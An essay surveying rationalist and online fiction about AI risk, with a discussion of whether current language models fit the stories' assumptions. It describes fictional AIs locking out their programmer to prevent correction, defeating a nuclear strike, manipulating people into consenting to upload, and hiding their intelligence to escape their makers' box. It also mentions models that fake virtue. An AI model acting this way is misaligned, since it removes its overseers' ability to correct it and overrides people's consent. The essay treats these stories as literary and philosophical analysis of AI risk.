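# Online and rationalist fiction about AI risk, 2002 to 2016

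## What these stories are, where they appeared and what ideas they assume

Online and rationalist fiction about AI risk is a small body of novels and short stories, most of them free on the web, that appeared between 2002 and 2016. In nearly all of them, people must deal with a superintelligence (a mind that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) or something that stands in for one. Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is the earliest of the main works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, followed with several short stories and a very long Harry Potter novel. *Friendship Is Optimal* by the pseudonymous Iceman, *The Metropolitan Man* by Alexander Wales and *Crystal Society* by Max Harms came later. "Rationalist" refers to the readers who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, first on the blog Overcoming Bias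 and from 2009 on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded.

In films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, people fight hostile machines. The online stories are more often about a machine that does what its maker asked, with terrible or at least very odd results. Print science fiction had already covered this subject. In the 1940s, Isaac Asimov wrote robot stories based on three built-in laws whose consequences surprised the engineers, and Williams used those laws for his own machine. The online stories differ from earlier science fiction more clearly in how they were published and what they were for than in their subject.

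Most of these stories were free to read, and several could hardly have been sold, because they borrow from Harry Potter, Superman and My Little Pony, which belong to companies. Longer works often appeared online a chapter at a time, with readers' replies underneath. In 2015 Yudkowsky paused his Harry Potter novel at its crisis and told readers to work out how the hero could escape, or they would get a shorter and sadder ending.

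Yudkowsky started a mailing list around 2001 and grew frustrated with how its members reasoned. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. His short stories appeared among his essays, on the same sites, and served some of the same purpose. Readers therefore have reason for some caution, because an author who is arguing for a position also decides what happens in the story.

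The release date of the first main work, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, is slightly uncertain. Williams wrote the novel in 1994, and Williams's page for it carries a copyright notice for 1994 and 2002. A blurb for the later paperback, reproduced on the book site BookOwl, puts the free release in January 2003. In a review on the technology site Slashdot, loucura! (2003) listed the publisher as Kuro5hin, a discussion site that closed for good in 2016. The table also includes Orion's Arm, a collaborative setting that is older than any of the main works and makes a useful contrast with them.

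| Date | Work | Author | Venue | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 onwards | Orion's Arm | M. Alan Kazlev and many others | Mailing list, then its own website | Godlike minds rule a galaxy in which humans survive |
| 2002 or 2003 | *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Roger Williams | Kuro5hin | A computer must prevent all harm to humans |
| 2008 | *That Alien Message* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Overcoming Bias | Humanity plays the part of the fast-thinking AI |
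| 2009 | *Failed Utopia #4-2* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Overcoming Bias | An AI makes people happy in the wrong way |
| 2009 | *Three Worlds Collide* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Overcoming Bias, later LessWrong | Humans meet two species with incompatible moralities |
| 2010–2015 | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | FanFiction.Net | Harry studies magic as a scientist |
| 2012 | *Friendship Is Optimal* | Iceman | FIMFiction, a My Little Pony archive | A game's AI satisfies human values with ponies |
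| 2014 | *The Metropolitan Man* | Alexander Wales | FanFiction.Net | Lex Luthor treats Superman as a threat to humanity |
| 2016 | *Crystal Society* | Max Harms | Self-published | Several minds with different goals share one robot |

### The ideas the stories share

Suppose a town library installs an optimizer, a system that searches for the actions that best achieve a goal, regardless of their side effects. The librarians want readers to return books on time, so they give the system a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that subtracts one point for every overdue book. With 400 books overdue, the score is −400. If the system sends reminder letters, either 200 or 300 books will stay overdue, with equal probability, so the expected score is −250. If it extends the lending period to a hundred years, no book is overdue and the score is 0, so it does that. This achieves the goal exactly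 as written, but readers no longer have to bring books back, and the shelves slowly empty.

A more intelligent system would still try to raise its score. It could predict that the librarians will be appalled, but their dismay isn't part of the score, so it would treat the prediction only as information about an obstacle. If the librarians restore the old lending period, the score falls again, which gives the system a reason to keep them away from the settings. This reasoning relies on what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Those who reject it hold, roughly, that a mind that truly understood what is good would be moved to pursue it. The stories mostly assume the thesis without arguing for it.

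The remaining idea concerns speed. Suppose the system rewrites its own program, the first rewrite takes 30 days, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then *n* rewrites take 60 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) days. When the library committee meets on day 30, one rewrite is done. By its next meeting, on day 60, any number could be done. Hardware would stop the process at some point, but the committee would have had only one meeting at which to act. This result depends on the time halving with each rewrite. If the easy gains come first and each rewrite takes a fifth longer than the last, the third is not ready until about day 109, and the committee has time to notice the lending period.

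Williams applied the first idea to his own novel in an afterword, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*. By the time he put the book online, a number of people were seriously planning for a "seed AI", a first system that improves itself and sets off the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human machines transform everything. Williams judged his fictional computer badly under-engineered by the standards of their theories. Asimov's laws do not separate short-term goals for a given project from the "supergoals" that define what a system is for, and the computer's goals consist of immediate human desires. He thought this might be adequate for a machine meant to pass for human in conversation, but plainly inadequate for one with godlike power.

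### Orion's Arm

Kazlev and Donna Malcolm Hirsekorn set up the Orion's Arm mailing list on 6 June 2000, planning to write a novel or a television script. Within the month the members had drifted from writing to worldbuilding. Orion's Arm's *The Early Years* attributes this largely to Anders Sandberg, who joined and sent in a great deal of material for about 18 months. They never wrote the novel. The project is an online encyclopaedia of the next ten thousand years with some short stories attached, which Borretti, in *The Best of Orion's Arm*, calls "a wiki without a franchise".

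Anyone may submit an article, a story or a picture to Orion's Arm. Under the ground rules in the project's introduction, matter cannot travel faster than light, matter and energy must be conserved, and even the most fantastic elements need a logical explanation. New material must also agree with what earlier contributors have established. Contributors keep their copyright but cannot later withdraw their work. Orion's Arm's *Contributing* explains this by comparing them to a bricklayer, who cannot take bricks back out of a shared house once other people's bricks rest on them.

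The project's central invention is a ranking of minds. Ordinary thinking beings, including humans, are at level S0. Above them are the "transapients", and each of their levels lies beyond a barrier that is very hard to cross. The highest minds are the "archailects", or AI gods. The table combines Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities* with two companion articles, *Singularity Levels* and *Transapients and Archailects*.

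| Level | Speed of thought against an ordinary mind | Number in the setting | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Thousands of times | More than ten trillion | Observes and corrects its own thinking as it happens |
| S2 | Millions | Over a billion | Thinks in layers, the outer ones rewriting the inner ones |
| S3 | Billions | Several million | Acts as a collective with one personality; makes crude wormholes |
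| S4 | Trillions | At least ten thousand | May use the senses of millions of people at once |
| S5 | Thousands of trillions | About five hundred | Makes artificial universes that no one can enter |
| S6 | Not given | A few dozen | Makes universes that others can enter |

Speed alone would not put a mind beyond understanding, since a slow reader can follow a quick mathematician given enough time. The contributors therefore add that each barrier requires a new form of thought. An ordinary person reconstructs a line of reasoning afterwards, step by step and often wrongly, whereas an S1 mind follows many of its own lines of thought at once. S1 minds also use languages in which word order carries no meaning, so they can utter all the words of a statement together. An S2 mind has a language that can convey a complete experience, such as the exact taste of apple pie to someone who has never seen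 an apple, and no S1 mind can understand it. An S3 mind can place ideas directly in an S2 mind, perhaps to the point of controlling it unnoticed. The article's fictional narrator is an ordinary being, and from S4 upwards the descriptions shrink to little more than numbers. This device is neat, and convenient for writers who cannot describe such a mind, but it assumes the gulf between levels without showing that there must be one.

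Beings of lower rank cannot establish an archailect's exact rank, and archailects tend not to reveal it, so much of what people believe about them rests on faith. An archailect rules each of the great "sephirotic" empires, which contributors describe as utopias that comfort some inhabitants and stifle others. On the main worlds an "angelnet", a haze of tiny machines, watches everyone and prevents accidents and violence. Earth belongs to a local deity intent on restoring its ecosystem, and few people are left there. Some transapients are friendly, while others are indifferent or hostile. Many superhuman beings of biological descent own lesser thinking beings, whose treatment depends on the owner's character.

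In a story with one decisive AI, the first system to pull ahead takes control. Its makers get one attempt at writing its utility function, which determines everyone's future. In Orion's Arm, thousands of powerful minds with different purposes coexist, so no single design error decides the outcome. People who dislike one AI god may be able to live under another or at the edge of settled space.

Kazlev had literary reasons for this arrangement. If everyone ascended there would be no space opera, and he disliked both the religious flavour of a collective ascension and the way films demonized AI. He defended the survival of humans by analogy with microbes, which did not become obsolete when complex animals appeared and instead gained more places to live. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because early animals had neither the means to clear away microbes nor a plan that required it, while a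 sufficiently powerful optimizer might have both. After 2002 the contributors added more dangerous regions, partly because a safer galaxy made for duller stories.

### Rational fiction and its rules

The later works in the timeline developed alongside a genre with stated standards. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Rationalist Fiction*, complained that readers can't do what Sherlock Holmes does because he has no method they could copy. He wanted characters who had learned their techniques from a shared body of training, authors who stated some of the principles, and scenes that put the reader in the character's place as the techniques were used. He could think of only two authors who fully met this standard, A. E. van Vogt and Marc Stiegler. One reader replied by recommending R. Scott Bakker's fantasy novels, whose coldly manipulative hero had given that reader a better idea of what superintelligences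 might do.

Yudkowsky began his Harry Potter novel the next year. Other writers tried the same approach on other people's worlds, among them Alicorn with *Luminosity*, a version of *Twilight*, and later Wales with *The Metropolitan Man*. A community of readers, many of the early ones from LessWrong, came together around such work on r/rational, a forum on the website Reddit. Fanlore's *Rational Fic*, an article in a wiki about fan culture, records the forum's own criteria:

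- intelligent characters solve problems through creative use of their knowledge and resources;
- the story makes clear the reasons behind characters' decisions;
- the climax has a satisfying, intelligent solution;
- the fictional world follows known, consistent rules;
- in the narrower class of "rationalist" fiction, the story also dwells on the characters' thinking or their attempts to reason better.

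Yudkowsky's original demand that readers learn a usable technique survives mainly in the last of these. Rational fiction in the broader sense is closer to a fair detective story, and LessWrong describes the ideal as a story whose reader could have found the answer first. The criteria have never been very firm. A participant in a *Rationalist fiction discussion* on the forum Sufficient Velocity saw no consensus on a strict definition beyond the one members had voted for, because readers had enjoyed different things in the Harry Potter novel. Fanlore cites critics who object that all good storytelling needs consistency, which would make the label almost meaningless.

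For plots about AI, though, the rules affected what readers took from the story. If careful engineers still cause a disaster, the reader has to ask what anyone could have done, which is the question these authors wanted to raise. A disaster that happens because an engineer forgot to lock a door suggests only that engineers should be more careful. The machine has to be clever for the same reason, since readers can avoid the question if it blunders at the crucial moment. The heroes of rational fiction also like to take the rules of a magical world literally and push them to an extreme that nobody intended, a habit which LessWrong, borrowing from gamers, calls "munchkining". The library's optimizer did the same with the lending period. Readers who had cheered Harry for finding loopholes in magic were well prepared to see how a machine might find one in its instructions.

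Consistency is limited evidence, however, because a fictional world can obey its own rules perfectly even when those rules are false. Williams conceded that his novel gives its computer powers that the real universe may not allow. Not all of the best-known AI stories pass the forum's test, either. Williams said that the programmer in his novel lets the machine get out of control when he might have stopped it, which is not careful engineering. A commenter in LessWrong's *Rationalfiction.io* thread also doubted that *Friendship Is Optimal* qualified, because its consequences were rational but the other characteristics did not apply.

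## Stories in which an AI grants wishes and gets the goal slightly wrong

The simplest case, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), has no AI in it. It describes an imaginary pocket device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine and resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, and this "future function" serves as a utility function. For example, if time resets with 99% probability when a fair coin lands heads and 1% probability when it lands tails, the coin will land tails with odds of 99 to 1.

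In the story, a wheelchair user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and nobody is within earshot. The device can't take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Some invented numbers help explain why the device favours the explosion. Suppose that without it a rescuer would have a one in a hundred chance of carrying her 30 metres away, while an explosion would have a one in a million chance of throwing her 100 metres. The rescue starts out 10,000 times more likely. But if every extra ten metres makes an outcome ten times more likely to escape a reset, whether or not she is alive, the extra 70 metres make the explosion ten million times more likely to escape one, and it ends up a thousand times more likely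 than the rescue.

The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and whatever the user wishes for, the device almost always resets any future in which the user presses it. The button is meant to prevent results that the user would hate, but it doesn't prevent those in which the user can't reach it. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck instead.

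Yudkowsky thought that people overlook such outcomes because they never consider plans they find repellent. Some early biologists, for example, expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding, but when experimenters applied it, the result was cannibalism. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", he wrote, because nobody can tell in advance which values will matter for judging the path the device takes. The argument depends on the device searching every physically possible future without favoring ordinary ones. A system that chose among familiar plans would usually call the fire brigade.

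### The Three Laws in *Prime Intellect*

In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the programmer Lawrence gives his machine three laws. It must not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless that would cause harm, and it must protect itself unless one of the other laws forbids it. In the code Williams describes, a register for each law holds the impact under that law if the machine acts, divided by the impact if it does not. When this fraction drops below 1, the machine has to act. If leaving a patient alone would do ten units of harm and treating her would do two, the fraction is 0.2, and the machine treats her whether or not anyone asked.

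Prime Intellect gains its power through a discovery in physics. Its chips communicate by the Correlation Effect, a fictional quirk of quantum mechanics that carries signals instantly over a few miles. The company that paid for the project wants military customers, but Lawrence refuses to give up the laws, so the company decides to close the project within two months. Prime Intellect looks for something commercially useful to offer. It asks for the company's test data, works out a new physics in less than a minute and finds that its own chips can move matter.

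Lawrence sees the danger and tries to add three rules. Prime Intellect accepts a ban on altering people without their permission and another on reading their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects the third, a ban on changing people's surroundings without permission, because the First Law already compels it to make such changes. In a hospital nearby, Caroline Hubert, who is 106, is dying of a morphine overdose, and Prime Intellect has begun to keep her heart beating. It needs more computing power to save her, so it copies its circuits into spare silicon. With the extra capacity, it works out that her underlying problem is old age, which will kill everyone else too.

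At this point Lawrence could still go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, though he isn't sure that would work, and he can't bring himself to do it. Soon afterwards an officer orders a nuclear strike on the site, but Prime Intellect has already replaced all the radioactive material on Earth. In Williams's story, the machine does all this without malice or any change of goal. A law against letting people come to harm requires little of a machine that can only talk, but it requires one that can reach everybody to take over.

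Prime Intellect later moves humanity into Cyberspace, a simulated world in which it can undo any death and grant almost any request. The characters call this the Change. Prime Intellect also shuts down about four hundred worlds with alien life. Lawrence's definition of "human" left out aliens, so their survival counted for nothing against even a tiny risk that they might one day do to people what people had done to them. Williams warns readers about the novel's extreme sexual and violent scenes, many of which involve "Death Jockeys", who arrange painful deaths for themselves because the machine always brings them back.

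Lawrence cannot repair any of this. While it was treating Caroline, Prime Intellect locked him out of the Debugger, the tool he used to edit its rules, and for nearly six hundred years he has been able to read its registers but not change them. The lockout follows from the same law as everything else, because a programmer who can rewrite the machine might cause harm with it. Lawrence once tricked it into displaying the fraction for showing him its new code, which was 1.065, slightly too high.

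Two people eventually bring down Prime Intellect by exploiting a gap in its concept of a human being. Some inhabitants of Cyberspace have learned to ask it to stimulate particular neurons in their brains, and once they find the right ones, they never do anything else. This is wireheading, or pleasure without achievement. Prime Intellect is banned from reading minds, but it can still grant these requests because the person specifies the neurons. It still counts these people as human, but with doubts. Caroline, young again and furious, argues to it that over an eternity everyone will end up like them, so the Change will destroy more people than it saved.

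The register for reversing the Change falls from 4.6 when she begins to 1.12 when she finishes. It drops to 1.002 when Lawrence says he agrees with her, and to 0.999 when he asks for the same stimulation. Prime Intellect must now undo the Change, but it lacks the resources and crashes. Lawrence had expected that everything might lock up forever, so this is a poor model for correcting an AI. The two of them wake on an empty Earth, though Williams leaves open the possibility that they are still in Cyberspace and that the machine has found a better way to keep them happy.

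In the afterword where he criticised the machine's confusion of projects and purposes, Williams said Lawrence's "real failure" was building an AI that prevents him from fixing what is wrong. He also thought good goals would not be enough, because any machine with imperfect knowledge or control will sometimes make mistakes. In his short story *Passages in the Void*, perfectly friendly machines make a mistake that leads to human extinction.

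Williams also doubted that people could be happy with endless ease. In casinos he had met card counters so skilled that they were visibly bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He argued that happiness is a state but life is a process, and that people enjoy solving a puzzle because it changes them. In *Technical Background*, he compared someone who carves a spear, kills a deer with it and eats the deer with someone who makes hydraulic cylinders on a lathe all day, and who may later walk around in a building without realising that one of those cylinders was in a crane that helped build it. In this comparison, Prime Intellect is the last cylinder anyone will ever have to make. He had not really believed this bleak conclusion in 1994, but he thought it deserved consideration. His own life supplied a small piece of evidence for it. He began a sequel but, as he explained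 in *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, put it aside while he taught himself alternative building techniques, which gave him the purpose his characters lack.

The novel partly contradicts Williams. To reach Lawrence, Caroline builds an outrigger canoe from spaceship parts, then rows and sails about 6,000 kilometres in 186 days, wholly absorbed in the work. People in Cyberspace can evidently still have hardship if they want it, but none of their tasks need doing, because the machine could do them all instantly. Williams may be right that this matters to people, but a few bored gamblers are weak evidence that it would matter to nearly everyone, forever.

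### Prohibitions, consent and ponies

The programmer in Yudkowsky's *Failed Utopia #4-2* spent years on his rules, while Lawrence had only minutes to write his extra ones. The programmer's AI must make people happy, which he believed contained every other worthwhile goal, and it must observe 107 precautions. It is forbidden to want to lie, to arrange people's lives like the words of a poem, or to tamper with their minds. It then makes itself vastly more intelligent in about three hours.

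Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes on Mars in a rejuvenated body beside the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, whom an AI created five minutes earlier. The AI has concluded that men and women cannot make each other as happy as possible because their desires are too poorly matched. Changing those desires would break one of its rules, so it has sent all the women to a distant place of their own and created new partners for everyone. The rule against altering minds is sensible, but it is also why Stephen loses his wife. Without it, the AI would presumably have altered them both, and few readers would consider that better.

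The AI predicts that humanity will be considerably happier in about a week. It can also predict every argument Stephen will make and knows exactly what people would have wanted it to do, but its goal doesn't take this into account. The programmer had reasoned that people are often mistaken about what will make them happy, so he left their objections off the list. He did include one real means of correction, a rule that the AI must die once 90% of humanity wants it dead. The AI dies under this rule minutes after the conversation begins, but nobody is returned home, because the programmer wrote no rule about undoing what the AI had already done.

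One of the first commenters wrote that the setup didn't sound so bad, since people would have to struggle to rebuild technology and find their families. Another objected that an AI able to understand ordinary speech would also understand what a speaker obviously meant, so a literal-minded genie was implausible. That objection is fair for many stories of this kind, but it doesn't apply to this one because the AI understands perfectly well what people mean.

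In Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal*, people have a right to refuse, which Stephen never had. Hanna, who runs a game studio, builds an AI called CelestAI for an official My Little Pony game. CelestAI plays the ruling princess, and its goal is to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". Hanna forbids it to upload anyone, or alter anyone's mind, without that person's agreement. In the story, uploading copies the brain and destroys it in the process.

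CelestAI talks to a growing number of players, learns what each of them wants, earns money and buys hardware. Once it has developed uploading, it offers people a permanent life inside the game, as ponies. The consent rule means they must agree, but CelestAI can satisfy their values far more fully in a world it controls, so it searches for whatever words and circumstances will persuade each person. It can try again after every refusal, and agreement is final. If every conversation had just a 2% chance of success, about 98% of people would have agreed after 200 of them. The real odds of holding out would be worse, because each departure leaves the outside world poorer and lonelier. Hanna uploads too, and CelestAI can empty the Earth without breaking the consent rule.

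Inside, CelestAI builds each uploaded person a separate social circle of ponies made to suit them. *Varieties of Doom* treats this as an answer to a real difficulty. If a machine surpasses everyone at everything, people may feel useless, and they may face that feeling alone because their friends would rather spend time with the machine. The new ponies have minds and satisfactions of their own, but CelestAI designed them to fit a particular person, much as Stephen's new partner was designed for him. This makes the friendships strange, since the ponies could hardly have failed to like that person.

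Whatever falls outside the definition of "human" fares much worse. CelestAI takes apart the Earth and then other planets for material to build computers. It also uses any aliens it meets who don't fit the definition, whereas the AI in Williams's novel keeps aliens in storage. In both stories, the most destructive part of the AI's goal is its definition of "human", which the programmer probably thought of as a detail.

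Other fans wrote stories in the same setting, the Optimalverse. The most ambitious is *Caelum Est Conterrens* by Chatoyance, whose title means roughly "heaven is terrifying". It follows a woman who is deciding whether to upload, and explores what an immortal mind does with unlimited time, a question Williams left to his afterword. Some of the uploaded repeatedly return to an earlier state and live through similar pleasures. Others keep growing until little of the original person is recognisable. Williams had suggested that a stable eternity would require periodic forgetting, which he expected people to find unpleasant. CelestAI can make forgetting pleasant, which some readers will find more disturbing.

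Readers disagree about whether the original is a horror story. *Varieties of Doom* calls it "quasi-utopian", which is easy to defend. Nobody who uploads grows old or dies, and CelestAI satisfies the values that people really have, including values for challenge, rather than a programmer's idea of happiness. Turning into a pony may seem minor compared with the deaths that would otherwise have happened. Those who see horror point to how CelestAI bargained for people's consent and to everything it destroyed outside the game. The two sides disagree less about the facts of the story than about whose satisfaction counts, and whether a choice is yours if somebody much cleverer arranged all the circumstances in which you made it. Someone who cares only about the experiences of the uploaded has little to object to. Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* presents the same dispute in another form, with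 the Super Happy People offering humanity a paradise that many of the characters would rather die than accept.

### Whether language models fit the pattern

In November 2023 Iceman wrote that *Friendship Is Optimal* was a product of its time. Language models learn human values from their training text, and they do not maximise a utility function. Nobody has to define "human" in code the way Hanna and Lawrence did. Williams had anticipated part of this in his technical notes, where he doubted that AI would develop as it does in his novel and expected real machines to need an education resembling a human childhood. He also doubted that their makers would understand them well enough to install anything like the three registers.

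The evidence supports Iceman on these points. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* lists a central utility function among the differences from humans that its author might have expected in language models but has not seen. There was never a period when the models could paraphrase chemistry or train schedules but not human ethics, and current models would not suggest blowing up the building. *Alignment is proven tractable* also rejects the picture of an over-literal genie, but warns that users can trick models into behaving badly and that models sometimes do so without being tricked.

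A machine can know what people value without acting on it. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the parable was about how much a designer must get an AI to want, and that he had never meant that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. His 2009 story *Failed Utopia #4-2* supports this, since its AI knows everything relevant and doesn't care. The defence is less convincing for Prime Intellect, which struggles for centuries with what "human" means.

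In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) raised a narrower objection. Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should have become more hopeful when GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, followed directions and kept within moral limits reasonably well. Barnett did not accuse them of predicting that AIs would fail to understand values. Part of the original problem was to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and a model that gives sensible moral answers comes fairly close to being such a function. The librarians with the overdue books could have asked such a model to rate each plan, and the hundred-year loan would have received a low rating.

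This seems to me a real advance on the wish-granting stories, but a limited one.

An optimizer that chose whichever plan the model rated highest would search for plans that the model wrongly approves, just as CelestAI searches for whatever gets people to say yes. The two sides also use "human values" differently. Some mean what people say they value when asked, which GPT-4 could report easily. MIRI means something closer to what people would want after ideal reflection, and nobody can yet check a model against that.

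In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov reported with some surprise that Davidad, a researcher who had planned to build a formal model of the entire world for the sake of safety, now worries much less. Davidad's reason is that AI models seem to have grasped a natural concept of the good and might become better still as they improve themselves. A contributor to the discussion of *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* warned that training might reward a character that displays virtue without caring about it, and that this character might behave quite differently once it held great power. The contributor thought that developers could avoid this by shaping the model's values well beforehand.

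A commenter on *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment* rejected its appeal to present models. In the commenter's view, the old argument concerns generally intelligent agents that remake the world to suit a goal, and anyone who wants to refute it must explain how such agents could exist without being dangerous. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether training will produce such agents.

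Language models without an effective long-term memory are also an easy case. *Alignment is proven tractable* points out that developers only have to keep such a model's behaviour good until its context, the text it is working from, resets. Prime Intellect, by contrast, has to behave well for nearly six hundred years. Training that covers only the situations its designers thought of could fail as the list of 107 precautions did. So a model might have learned human values from text, as Iceman said, and still not act on them in a situation it wasn't trained for.

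## Stories about superhuman reasoning, alien values and conflicting goals

The wish-granting stories take the machine's abilities for granted and focus on the goals its maker gave it. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is about the abilities themselves, and it is told from the machine's side. Humanity plays the AI, and its makers are slow, not very bright aliens who keep it in a box.

### Humanity in the box

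The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one star a second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The changes can be read as ones and zeros, which form a picture with 256 rows, 512 columns and 32 bits in each cell. The picture contains 4,194,304 bits, so at about one bit a second it takes about seven weeks to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later.

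Scientists spend the ten years on the first picture and are left with two theories. Either the grid shows objects from a five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by fixed rules. To check themselves, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The second picture fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third shows how the movements speed up or slow down, and by the fifth there are no surprises. Humanity concludes that it is living in a simulation. Millennia later, it realises that the creatures in the pictures are moving their tentacles to teach it the word "rock".

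From the time the aliens start speaking to the end of the story, three days pass for them and half a billion years on Earth. If their day is as long as ours, one alien second lasts about 1,900 human years, and the ten-year wait between pictures is about five thousandths of a second for them. The humans hide how clever they are, study their makers' psychology, talk them into allowing a connection to their network, and use it to gain the means to act in the outside world. The aliens never suspect anything. They are worse placed than the library committee with its monthly meetings, because thousands of years pass on Earth while one of them finishes a sentence.

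Yudkowsky was answering people who say that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from finite data. He agreed, since a single bit cannot, on average, remove more than half of the probability on the remaining hypotheses. With 1,024 equally likely theories, ten bits that each split the remaining theories evenly will leave one. A bit that splits the probability unevenly removes less on average. If theories holding 1% of the probability predict "bright" and the rest predict "dim", a bright star removes 99% of the probability, but this happens only one time in a hundred, and a dim star removes only 1%. The expected reduction is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%.

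This limit is still very high. Even if the picture were so repetitive that only one bit in a thousand carried new information, the remaining 4,194 bits could in principle pick out one theory from at least 10^1,200. Nobody could list that many, so the scientists would reach the limits of their thinking long before they ran out of data. Yudkowsky compared this to a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for a fireproof suit to withstand.

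He then claimed, more boldly, that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps behind Newton's theory. The pseudonymous titotal, a computational physicist, disputed this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). A few frames would teach a clever observer a good deal, perhaps including that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate, but each later frame would add less. Nothing in the film suggests that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so they fall side by side without drawing together. To arrive at Newton's law, the observer would have to suppose that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier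 than anything in view was out of shot. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would explain the same film more simply. titotal also revealed that the article's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

One reader replied that general relativity, written as an equation, may be about as simple as Newton's law, though much harder to calculate with, and that the film fits both. A superintelligence should therefore keep both on its list. This reply makes Yudkowsky's sentence defensible but much weaker, because nobody can do much with a theory that is only on a list. titotal has the better argument about the apple, but the escape does not depend on it. The humans have plenty of time and learn the aliens' physics largely by reading the aliens' own papers, much as a language model starts with papers other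 people wrote.

In 2022 a LessWrong member tested a milder version of the idea. Readers had two weeks to find the short program that had generated a file of unexplained binary data, and they found it in two days. The file held 2,095 numbers. After the first three, each was calculated from earlier ones by simple arithmetic, such as halving one number or subtracting one from another. The organiser counted the result in favour of intelligence but admitted that the puzzle had been too easy, because the numbers were in a format that ordinary computers use. *Challenge* was a much harder follow-up, and its author would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it.

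A simulated alien signal took people far longer to decode. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a European spacecraft at Mars sent it in May 2023 as part of an art project, and a father and daughter needed about a year to find that it depicted five amino acids. People designed all these messages for other people, so they are a weak test of whether anyone could read a truly alien one, and an even weaker test of what a mind with a million years to spare could do.

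### Babyeaters and Super Happy People

Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is set in a future where humanity reached the stars but AI never worked. An exploding star draws ships from three species to the same place, and the two alien species have values about as foreign to the human crew as a badly designed AI's might be.

In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew's psychologist works out how the Babyeaters developed their values. Their ancestors had hundreds of young at a time and took up farming early. Each tribe kept its young together in a pen but could not grow enough food for them all. Thinning out the children benefited the tribe, but each parent benefited from adding more, so tribes punished anyone who spared their own. The emotions that enforced this rule later became the basis of honour and friendship. Babyeaters love their children, who can talk and who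 protest as the adults eat them. Only about one in a hundred survives. Modern technology would have let each Babyeater have just one child, but the species chose not to limit births because its word for "good" means "to eat children".

The Super Happy People have rid themselves of pain and want to rid everyone else of it. The humans dislike suffering but regard some grief and embarrassment as part of a life worth having. The Super Happies, by far the most powerful of the three species, propose a compromise. Humans will give up pain, the Babyeaters' young will no longer suffer, and all three species will eat infants that have never become conscious. In return, the Super Happies will take up art and humour. The Babyeaters refuse, but the Super Happies plan to change them anyway, so in practice the weaker species can only choose whether to agree to the changes.

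Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the first, humanity accepts. In the second, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity stuns the commander, and the crew blow up the star of a human colony, Huygens, to cut the route between the aliens and the rest of humanity. The colony's fifteen billion people have less than four hours to leave. Yudkowsky told readers that the second ending would become the "True Ending" only if someone proposed that solution in the comments before he posted the first ending the next day. Several people suggested destroying Huygens, so the second ending became the "True Ending".

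Readers had shown that they could find the option, but not all of them agreed with it. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions is that the other ending, which Yudkowsky labelled "Normal", is better. One commenter complained that the changes did not seem bad enough to justify killing 15 billion people. At least one reader sided with the Super Happies partly because Yudkowsky's future humans had legalised rape. Yudkowsky may have meant to show that a life without pain would lack something essential, but many attentive readers did not take that from the story.

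The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts recommended Yudkowsky's story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), while Yudkowsky was still posting it. Watts admired the aliens' biology and compared the story to a first-contact tale by a Jonathan Swift who knew game theory. He also noticed that the crew, who are sure eating babies is wrong, struggle to explain why.

Yudkowsky thinks humans can have a perfectly good reason even if it would not move a Babyeater. In the discussion under *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, he called himself a moral cognitivist, someone who thinks that moral statements are true or false. He argued that the translation program has used one word for two different subjects, so humans and Babyeaters do not disagree about morality. With a better translation, they could agree about which acts are moral and which are "babyeating", and each species would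 go on caring about its own subject.

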